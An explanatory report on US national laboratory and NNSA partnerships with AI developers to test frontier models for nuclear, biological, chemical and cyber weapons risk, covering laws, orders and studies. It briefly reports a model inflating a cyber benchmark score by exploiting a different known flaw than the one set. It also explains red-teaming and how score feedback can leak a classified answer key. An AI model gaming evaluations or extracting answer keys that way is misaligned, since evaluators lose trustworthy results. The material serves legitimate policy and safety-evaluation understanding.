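# US national laboratory partnerships with AI developers on weapons-relevant evaluation

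## The laboratories, the developers and the work they do together

Since 2024, the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories have tested whether commercial AI models could help someone make a weapon. The best-documented tests are of two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both are built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. The most capable models at any given time are called "frontier models".

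AI companies run many of their own tests for dangerous capabilities, and they can hire biologists, chemists and computer-security specialists to help. People with classified knowledge of how nuclear weapons work are harder to hire, and without that knowledge a tester can't be sure whether a chatbot's answer about these weapons is correct, useless or dangerous. The US government holds that knowledge, largely in a few laboratories. These laboratories also employ biologists and are equipped for biology experiments, so OpenAI could turn to one of them for a study unrelated to nuclear weapons.

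### The Department of Energy, NNSA and the weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy designs, produces and maintains American nuclear warheads, and the Department of Defense operates the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. In 2000, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, for the warhead work. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) lists four NNSA missions: maintaining the stockpile, supplying reactors to the nuclear navy, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and countering terrorists or other adversaries who might get hold of a nuclear or radiological device.

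NNSA deals with chatbots because of the last two missions. Wendin Smith, its deputy under secretary for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the agency about its tests of Claude. The Department of Energy says on its web page *AI* that, through NNSA, it leads the government's safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, and that it coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government.

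The department has 17 national laboratories. Ten of them come under its Office of Science, among them centres for particle physics and fusion research. NNSA oversees three, and these are the weapons laboratories:

- Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico dates from 1943 and the wartime bomb project, and has about 12,800 permanent employees.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California dates from 1952 and has about 8,600.
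- Sandia National Laboratories, founded in 1949 with sites in both states, has about 14,200.

Los Alamos and Livermore have between them designed the nuclear part of every American warhead. Sandia designs the non-nuclear components that arm, fuse and fire the weapon, and the fit between the warhead and the missile or aircraft that delivers it. Several other national laboratories contribute to the weapons programme but have not designed whole weapons. Testing a chatbot on nuclear weapons requires people who can recognise a correct answer to a design question, and the weapons laboratories are the obvious place to find them.

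### Private contractors run the laboratories

Few of the people who work at these laboratories are federal employees. The Congressional Research Service puts NNSA's federal staff at around 2,000, a number Congress limits, while the nuclear complex's whole workforce was 62,465 in the 2023 fiscal year, or about thirty contractor employees for each federal employee. The government owns the sites and the equipment. A private organisation hires the scientists and runs the laboratory from day to day under a management and operating contract, and NNSA pays and supervises it.

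Triad National Security runs Los Alamos under contract. The University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation, formed the company. The Department of Energy's contract list, *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), gives June 2018 as the award date and October 2028 as the end of the current term. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs Sandia. The same list shows contractors at 16 of the 17 laboratories, so the arrangement is not limited to weapons work.

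An AI company's government partner can therefore be either a federal agency or a laboratory run by a contractor. Anthropic began working with NNSA, the federal agency, in April 2024, and laboratory staff took part. Three months later, OpenAI announced its study with Los Alamos, where the scientists work for the contractor, Triad.

### The terms of the tests

A weapons-relevant evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could help someone make or use a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. OpenAI, for example, put its o1 model through a set of tests on the development of nuclear and radiological weapons. It reported the outcome in the model's system card, which is the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. (OpenAI used the name "model card" for the equivalent report on its gpt-oss models, which anyone may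 download, on the ground that other people would build them into many different systems.)

The o1 system card illustrates why developers go to the Department of Energy. OpenAI judged that the model could not meaningfully assist in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. But the company also said that its assessment was limited because it had used no classified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the department.

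Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to get harmful output from it. NNSA's specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could use it to help them make a nuclear weapon. They were then due to test its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme scheduled to run until February 2025. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that Anthropic would not disclose the findings because the testing was sensitive.

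Experts who red-team a model can establish what it will tell someone who knows what to ask, but red-teaming alone can't establish how much the answers would help someone who doesn't. That help is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than the same person could do without it. Nobody can attempt an unfamiliar task for the first time twice, so in practice researchers compare a group that has the model with a group that doesn't.

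For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees at Los Alamos with no experience of bench biology. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Uplift is the amount by which the ChatGPT group does better, if the difference is larger than chance would explain. OpenAI's researchers had earlier reported a "mild uplift" from GPT-4, but they measured it on written tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted to measure what they call real uplift, an improvement in people's hands-on work.

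Researchers measure uplift with a proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one, because it would be reckless to ask novices to make something dangerous. The Los Alamos volunteers had to get *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Romero-Severson and colleagues considered this a reasonable stand-in for procedures that a malicious person might find useful. This judgement is hard to check, because no responsible laboratory will run the dangerous version for comparison. Readers of an uplift result therefore have to decide how much to rely on the resemblance between the two tasks.

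### Testing, safeguards and supply

Companies and laboratories use the word "partnership" for at least three activities: testing a model for danger, building safeguards for it, and giving it to the laboratory's own scientists as a tool. The red-teaming of Claude and the Los Alamos study of ChatGPT are examples of testing, which produces findings about the model.

The main example of a safeguard is a classifier that grew out of the red-teaming. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign, which it compared to an email spam filter. (The term "classifier" is unrelated to the classification of government secrets.) The laboratories and NNSA thus helped build part of Anthropic's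 own product, which the company then applied to its users' conversations. Anthropic made the classifier public in August 2025 (Salem, *NNSA teams up with AI company*, 2025).

Developers also supply models to the laboratories. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Engadget, in *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, reported that about 15,000 scientists would have access to OpenAI's models. By the end of August NNSA (2025) reported that the models were running. They were there for scientists to use in national-security research.

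The announcements do not always separate these activities. On 10 July 2024, each partner in the ChatGPT study published its own account of it. OpenAI (2024) presented a "bioscience research partnership" and mentioned a drug company and a cancer-screening firm that already used its technology. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) presented the same study as a way to improve the safety of frontier models and wrote mostly about biological threats. Neither account is false, because an experiment that measures how much a chatbot helps a beginner with laboratory work is relevant to both medicine and misuse.

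The word "evaluate" can also cause confusion. In February 2025 Anthropic announced that it would take part in the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where scientists from several national laboratories would evaluate AI models, including the new Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on "scientific research and national security applications". The tasks Anthropic described were searching the literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, writing code and analysing results, all of which test how useful a model is. But the same announcement also mentioned the Top Secret testing of April 2024, so a hurried reader might think that a thousand scientists had checked Claude for danger.

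A model's good performance at a laboratory event is not evidence that it is safe. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since a model that plans experiments well for a government chemist may also plan them well for someone who intends harm. A laboratory that uses a developer's model also comes to rely on a product it may later have to evaluate.

### The main arrangements, 2024 to 2026

The table sorts the main events by kind of work. It includes two government orders because they changed the terms on which developers and agencies deal with each other.

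| Date | Event | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anthropic and NNSA begin testing Claude in a Top Secret environment | Testing |
| July 2024 | OpenAI and Los Alamos announce a study of ChatGPT in a biology laboratory | Testing |
| January 2025 | OpenAI agrees to supply its models to the three weapons laboratories | Supply |
| August 2025 | Anthropic announces the nuclear classifier, built with NNSA and the laboratories | Safeguard |
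| December 2025 | Los Alamos scientists release the paper on their ChatGPT study | Testing |
| February 2026 | The Trump administration orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Supply |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI each sign a testing agreement with the Department of Commerce | Testing |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government testing of AI models' cyber capabilities | Testing |

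The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, concerns hacking and leaves nuclear and biological weapons aside.

### What the other developers have arranged

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. These agreements are the closest equivalent other large developers have to the arrangements of Anthropic and OpenAI, but with a different partner. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before their release, in classified settings if necessary, and often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs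 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with the Commerce Department body now called CAISI. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, reported that CAISI had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Both companies also have partnerships with national laboratories, while Google and Microsoft do not appear to have announced a testing arrangement with one. Department of Energy specialists may still help test Google's and Microsoft's models, because NIST says that evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests, though it names no laboratory.

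Google's announced work with the laboratories is limited to supplying tools. Google DeepMind is giving scientists at all 17 laboratories access to its research tools, beginning with AI co-scientist, a system built on its Gemini model. This reaches more laboratories than OpenAI did with Venado, but it doesn't show outsiders whether anyone has tested Gemini for help with weapons.

Neither Meta nor Amazon is among the five companies in the Commerce agreements of 2024 and May 2026. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon have published their own evaluation of the company's Nova Premier model, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking and the ability to automate AI research. They combined automated question sets with expert red-teaming and uplift studies. The outside assessors included Nemesys Insights, a private firm, according to the OECD's *Catalogue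 of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A developer can evidently do much of this evaluation without a government laboratory. On nuclear weapons, though, OpenAI's caveat about o1 would apply to any company whose assessors worked only from unclassified information.

The laboratories' work could also reach developers that have no agreement with them. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, so that other companies could build their own version with NNSA. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is meant to help member firms develop a common understanding of nuclear threats, tests and safeguards. It publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, out of concern that a publication on the subject might help or attract people who want to do harm.

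## Which tests need a government laboratory

A private evaluator can test a model for dangerous knowledge if its staff can write good questions, recognise a correct answer and lawfully tell the developer how the model did. Private firms already do this in biology, chemistry and computer security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 hinders such testing for nuclear weapons.

### Information that is secret from the start

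The Act controls a category of information called Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946 and redefined in 1954. The definition, reproduced on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, covers all information about:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

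Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it to another category. The 1954 Act allows declassification if publication would carry no "undue risk" to national security. This standard is looser than the one Congress set in 1946, and the government has since released a great deal to industry and the public. But the definition can still cover a single number if it concerns the design of a weapon.

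Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that Restricted Data is what specialists call "born classified", meaning that information that fits the definition belongs to the category from the moment it exists. Officials can only remove information from the category, whereas most other government secrets become secret when an official decides they should. The rule exists because a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it has to be controlled immediately.

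Who produces the information also makes no difference. A physicist who worked out a detail of a weapon at home, with no government connection, would have created Restricted Data. The Act doesn't forbid the work itself, but she couldn't pass the result to anyone without authorisation. Quist points out that she might not even have the right to keep it.

In 1998 the Department of Energy made the rule less automatic for private citizens and companies. Its new regulations required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to personally approve, in writing, any decision to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The Secretary first did this in June 2001, for information about a laser method of separating isotopes. The same regulations allowed the department to classify new information in a field it had already declassified, as long as the information had not spread widely.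 A language model could produce such information by combining published facts into a new result.

### What the Progressive case left open

Private parties have usually complied when the government objected to a publication. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

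In 1979 another magazine, *The Progressive*, refused to give way over an article it planned to publish, in which the activist Howard Morland claimed to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Morland had compiled his information from public sources, but the Department of Energy maintained that it was Restricted Data. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal trial judge, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction that stopped publication while the case went on. The government dropped the case because essentially the same information had appeared elsewhere. Quist describes it as the only time the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that wouldn't comply.

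The lawsuit therefore tested whether the government could stop someone from publishing a nuclear secret he had pieced together from open sources. One judge provisionally decided that it could. No appeals court ruled on the question, so it remains unsettled whether the First Amendment allows the government to apply the "born classified" rule to people who never had access to secrets.

A language model trained on public text, like Morland's article, draws on published sources. If the model assembled an accurate account of a weapon from them, its developer would be in roughly the magazine's position, with no clear precedent to rely on. The developer therefore has good reason to involve the government before testing whether the model can produce such an account.

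### Clearance and the need to know

Anyone who wants access to Restricted Data needs a security clearance. The Department of Energy's full clearance is the Q clearance, and the lower L clearance gives limited access. People must also need the information for their work, and they may have only as much of it as the work requires. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, used this same "need to know" principle.

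An AI company can't solve the problem of checking a chatbot's weapons-related answers by hiring a retired weapons designer. A clearance held for government work doesn't give the designer a need to know for a company's private project. The designer would also have to keep silent about past work, even if a colleague asked whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

### How a mark can give away a secret

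A test of a chatbot's nuclear knowledge has four parts that could each contain Restricted Data. The question might reveal which feature of a weapon matters, the model's answer might be accurate, and the answer key contains the correct answers. The mark, even if it is only the word "correct", confirms that a particular statement is true. The Atomic Energy Act's phrase "all data" about weapon design is broad enough to include an expert's confirmation of a design detail, although the Act has no special provision for marks.

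A non-nuclear example illustrates the last point. Suppose a developer has a question with four possible answers, A to D, which it considers equally likely, and the correct answer is secret. It submits all four to a government examiner, who returns only the marks: wrong, wrong, right, wrong. The developer now knows that the answer is C, although the examiner never told anyone. Marks for A, B and D would have been enough to identify C by elimination. Even a single "wrong" for A would raise the chance of each remaining option from one in four to one in three.

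The examiner could try to protect the answers by reporting only a total. Suppose the test has ten questions of the same kind. The developer answers A to all of them and notes its score. It then changes its first answer to B and submits the test again:

- If the total rises, B is right.
- If the total falls, A was right.
- If the total stays the same, both are wrong, and one more attempt with C will show whether the answer is C or D.

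Each question takes at most two extra submissions, so the developer can recover the whole answer key in 21 submissions without seeing a mark for any individual question.

A developer can teach its model the secret answers without any bad intent. Each new version it submits for testing gives a different set of answers to the same questions, and using the scores to train the next version would teach the model which answers are correct.

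An examiner can reduce the leak by hiding the questions, limiting the number of attempts or giving only a broad verdict. Each precaution also makes the result less useful to the developer, which wants to know exactly what its model got wrong. Someone with access to the classified facts has to decide how much detail is safe to release, and a private evaluator without that access can't do that.

### What a developer can test alone

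A developer can still ask its model unclassified questions. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the tests behind the company's caveat about classified information.

Nine nuclear and radiological specialists tried in 42 conversations to get weapons help from a version of o1 without safety training. They rated each conversation on OpenAI's scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical risk. Four conversations were first rated High, but OpenAI sent these to additional experts, who lowered them all. The final count was 32 Low and 10 Medium. The released version of o1, which had safety training, refused every Medium and High prompt, and OpenAI rated it Low overall.

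OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to the spread of weapons. On these, o1 outperformed the earlier GPT-4o by 20%. The other had 87 harder questions on subjects such as radiation exposure and sabotage of nuclear facilities. These required expert knowledge and calculation, and o1 scored 70%.

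These tests can show that a model knows much of what an expert without access to secrets knows, but not whether it can fill the gap between public knowledge and a working weapon. In the four disputed conversations, a classified reference might have settled the experts' disagreement about how dangerous the answers were, but OpenAI could only ask for more opinions. If any of the nine specialists had once held a Q clearance, they could not have told OpenAI that the model had arrived at a secret.

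Unclassified testing is more informative about radiological weapons than about nuclear weapons. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Many of these materials are used in medicine and industry, and most information about them falls outside the definition of Restricted Data.

OpenAI's later documents give less attention to nuclear testing. For the *GPT-4.5 System Card* in February 2025, OpenAI ran the two question sets but not the expert conversations. It repeated the caveat it had made about o1 and added that anyone building a weapon would also face physical obstacles, because fissile material and the plants that produce it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide.

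Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, placed nuclear and radiological capabilities among its "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not commit to measuring at each major release. If a model proved capable in this area, OpenAI planned to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, partly because handling classified information is complicated.

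OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) acknowledges that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Its upper thresholds name only biological and chemical threats, so OpenAI has not specified how much nuclear help from a model would be too much. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it assigned the model risk levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

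xAI did not evaluate Grok 4's radiological or nuclear capabilities, according to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025). The company judged the risk of malicious use to be generally low, given the strength of existing controls on the spread of weapons.

The argument from physical obstacles is persuasive for a terrorist group, which would struggle to get plutonium even with a very capable chatbot, but less so for a government that already has enrichment plants and lacks only the design knowledge. In both cases, the developer can't use the argument to determine what information its model can provide.

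### Biology and chemistry

Biological information is classified only if an official decides to classify it, as the government can do with particular pieces of biodefence work. Most of the knowledge that a would-be attacker needs is in journals and textbooks. Private evaluators can therefore write the questions, answers and marking scheme themselves.

OpenAI used several outside organisations to evaluate o1. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national-security work, helped write questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, supplied 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Experts from Signature Science, another firm with national-security expertise, tested whether o1 could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium risk and 12 Low,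 and found that o1 gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

Private testing has continued as models have improved. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio that virologists had written and reviewed. Astra scored about 56%, while 36 human experts had averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's test. SecureBio also ran its own tests before the release, including some on a version that would not refuse biological requests. OpenAI did not need classified information to conclude that it should treat Astra as High risk in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model might give beginners meaningful help with known threats.

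Government testing in biology doesn't always involve a national laboratory. CAISI, under its former name, gave o1 multiple-choice questions about biology research. In the results NIST published, o1 did better when it could use bioinformatics software.

A national laboratory can still contribute intelligence, among other things. An agency that knows what hostile groups have attempted, and where they failed, can direct testers to the tasks that matter most. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in defence against chemical and biological weapons, and secure computing among the government capabilities that "no private company can replicate". OpenAI was arguing for a federal role in AI safety, but its point about intelligence is hard to dispute.

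Facilities are a weaker reason to use a national laboratory. A study like the one at Los Alamos needs benches, equipment and safety staff, which a national laboratory has in one place, but universities and companies have laboratories too. In some of its tests of Astra, OpenAI asked the model to predict the results of experiments that outside scientists had carried out but not published, so the company could compare the model's predictions with real measurements.

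Practical experience is also available outside government. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and rarely write down. Gryphon Scientific collected 50 questions about such knowledge from virologists and molecular biologists, based on problems from their own careers. A government laboratory may employ people with more direct experience of the most dangerous agents, but a developer can do much of the testing without them.

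Chemistry receives less attention than biology. OpenAI focuses on biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, not for legal reasons, and it uses those tests as an indicator for both fields.

### Cybersecurity

Testers can often score a model's cybersecurity work without a secret answer key. If the model produces an attack meant to break into a program, the tester runs it and sees whether it works.

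OpenAI tested Astra with ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. An automatic grader checked how far each attack got, and Astra got the maximum score. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because in one task Astra had recalled a different known flaw and exploited it instead, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a private security company, and concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's scale.

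The government's main expertise in hacking is at the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so a developer who wanted help from the government's best hackers would not normally start with a nuclear weapons laboratory. The agency knows about foreign intelligence services' methods and about sensitive government systems that private testers can't examine. It also has a role under the executive order of June 2026, which relies on a classified threshold of cyber capability. Private firms can measure how well a model attacks a browser, but they can't determine whether it has crossed that threshold because they aren't allowed to see it.

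The table compares the fields.

| Field | How testers know an answer is right | What private evaluators can do | What they need from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Comparison with facts that are often Restricted Data | Test general and expert knowledge with unclassified questions | Classified answers, cleared specialists and a decision on what results to release |
| Radiological weapons | Mostly public science and expert judgement | Test much of the relevant knowledge | Intelligence on threats and the security of materials |
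| Biology and chemistry | Published science, expert judgement and experiments | Write and mark tests, question experts and run laboratory studies | Intelligence on threats, and sometimes facilities or rare experience |
| Cybersecurity | The attack works or fails | Run realistic attacks and search for new flaws | Knowledge of classified systems, methods and thresholds |

### Could a private contractor do the nuclear tests?

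Private companies already handle nuclear secrets. Triad does so at Los Alamos, and other firms employ people with Q clearances. If Triad's staff can judge a chatbot's answer about a warhead, it seems arbitrary to say that an independent testing company can't.

Under current regulations, corporations and partnerships can apply for permits to see Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Commission began letting industrial study teams see this information in 1951 and set up a permit system for businesses in 1955. But it designed the permits for civil uses of atomic energy, such as power reactors, and a company that wants to test a chatbot on weapon design needs a different kind of information.

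Access through a permit also depends on the government's continuing consent. In the 1960s four companies had permits to research gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, using private staff and money. The commission later asked them to stop, and they did.

A private testing company would therefore need a government sponsor. The Department of Energy would have to decide that the test served an official purpose, because otherwise the company's staff would have no need to know the answers. The staff would also need clearances, and the company would need approved buildings and computers. Triad meets these conditions through its contract with NNSA.

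An evaluator would also need to be free of conflicts of interest. A firm that depends on AI developers for its income has a reason to avoid displeasing them, and outsiders who can't see the classified evidence would struggle to tell whether this had affected a result. Federal rules require government-sponsored research centres, including the contractor-run national laboratories, to work objectively and independently and avoid such conflicts. These rules give the government a formal basis for asking about conflicts, though they don't make a laboratory neutral in every respect, since the weapons laboratories also use OpenAI's models.

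A private company that met all these conditions could do the tests, so the objection is right that public ownership is not essential. The company would then be working for the government on terms much like Triad's. Anthropic, explaining why it had gone to NNSA, claimed only that the sensitivity of the information made evaluation difficult "for a private company acting alone". Wendin Smith of NNSA told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" to support such tests. She was speaking for her own agency, but the claim is plausible for weapon design, where a new contractor would have to recruit most of its experts from the same three laboratories.

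## Which part of the government asks for the tests

Congress has not required AI developers to submit their models for weapons-relevant evaluation. Presidents have instead called for the tests in executive orders and national security memoranda, which mainly direct federal agencies and which a later president can cancel. President Biden's instructions gave the Department of Energy a large part in the testing, but President Trump has rescinded them. Trump's June 2026 order deals with hacking. Testing AI models for nuclear risks now depends on an agreement between two departments and on the general authority of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

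### The order behind the Los Alamos study

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan the department's tools and facilities for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to detect whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, or a threat to critical infrastructure or energy security. The order also required companies building the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests to the Department of Commerce, but not to give the Department of Energy access to a model.

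Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced their study about two weeks before the deadline. The laboratory presented the new evaluations as support for the order, under which the department's laboratories had been "entrusted to help evaluate the capabilities of AI frontier models". OpenAI cited the same order. The order bound only the government, and OpenAI could have declined to take part.

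Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study continued, and the Los Alamos scientists released their paper eleven months later. The department could still agree to run tests after the rescission, because its power to make agreements comes from the law that created it. But it was no longer instructed to test, so it lost its deadline and probably some of its case for money and staff.

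### What the 2024 memorandum assigned

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, of 24 October 2024, made the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the government's main point of contact for AI developers. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified pre-release testing for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy instead.

The department, acting mainly through NNSA, had three deadlines:

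- By late February 2025 it was to seek the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, on systems that could handle Restricted Data.
- By late April 2025 it was to finish its first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right classification level.
- By late July 2025, and at least once a year after that, it was to report to the President on what it had found, whether anyone needed to take corrective action, and whether its methods were good enough.

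Corrective action could include steps to stop the disclosure of Restricted Data, so the White House had foreseen that a commercial model might produce some. NNSA was to test unmodified models and, where appropriate, models given extra training that might make them more capable. The memorandum also called for "legal tooling" to move companies' models into government facilities quickly, which suggests officials expected both paperwork and technology to be obstacles.

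Classified testing in biology and chemistry was at an earlier stage. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had until May 2025 to draw up a plan for it, and the Department of Energy had until July to start a pilot project. The NSA was to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. Every agency that tested models had to send its results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

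The institute also had to test at least two frontier models before their release. FedScoop noted that the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

All these deadlines fell after Biden left office. Trump rescinded the executive order at once but left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months. None of the annual reports on nuclear risk appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the department met its deadlines.

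The assignments ended on 5 June 2026, when Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum is mostly about giving soldiers and intelligence officers access to AI. It mentions the Secretary of Energy several times but does not direct him to test commercial models for nuclear or biological risks.

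One provision gave the Secretary of Energy, the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect AI technology from theft and attack, including attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers. The partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises", but these could focus entirely on whether a spy can steal a model, without testing what the model knows about weapons.

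The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national-security use, and gives that job to the Secretary of Defense, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence. A classified annex was due by early September 2026 "to address sensitive national security issues". The annex might assign nuclear testing to NNSA, but the published text does not indicate whether it does.

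### The agreement between Energy and Commerce

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Department of Commerce may have outlasted both of Biden's documents. It took effect that August, two months before the national security memorandum, and divides the work much as that one does. The Department of Energy leads classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats. It also performs evaluations for chemical and biological threats, but Commerce leads the unclassified work on those threats and on cybersecurity.

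Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. The national laboratories take part in testing at the direction of the Energy Department or NNSA, within the terms of their management contracts. Commerce staff can access classified results only if they have the right clearance and a need to know.

The two departments left each other free to work with anyone else, so a developer can still approach NNSA directly. Anthropic did so months before the agreement existed.

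The agreement runs for five years, until August 2029, and neither department appears to have announced an early end. It cites Executive Order 14110 as background, but its legal authority comes from statutes that remain in force, so the order's revocation did not necessarily end the agreement. The agreement is weak because it is not binding. It provides no money, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

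### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In November 2024 the government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring the different testers together. According to the Department of Energy, the AI Safety Institute chaired it, and the first members included the department and ten of its laboratories. The members were to coordinate research and testing on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

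The Taskforce's current status is unclear. The government does not appear to have announced that it closed the Taskforce, and in May 2026 evaluators from other agencies could still take part in CAISI's tests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name but keeping the testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, focusing mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list left out nuclear weapons, in keeping with the earlier division of work.

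In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan warned that the most powerful models might soon create new risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks, working with their developers and other agencies with relevant expertise. This appears to put CAISI in the lead even in the nuclear field, where Biden had put the Department of Energy, though CAISI would still need the department's specialists to judge the models' answers. The plan only makes recommendations and includes none of the reporting duties that Biden imposed.

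The plan is still current policy. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST presented its October 2026 guidance on AI incidents as progress on one of the plan's recommendations.

The plan relies on CAISI's voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered five developers. The Congressional Research Service says the two oldest, with OpenAI and Anthropic, give NIST access to major new models before and after public release.

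CAISI, which negotiates access to models for two departments, has been less stable. After Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which reads like an automated summary of the same report and deserves some caution, put the centre's annual budget at $10 million and said it had only an acting director, after one director was fired within days and the next resigned within months.

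### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 three days before he replaced Biden's memorandum. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out a process for testing new models:

1. The Treasury, the Department of Defense (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had to consult NIST and several White House officials.
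2. The process had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of Defense.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
5. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
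6. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

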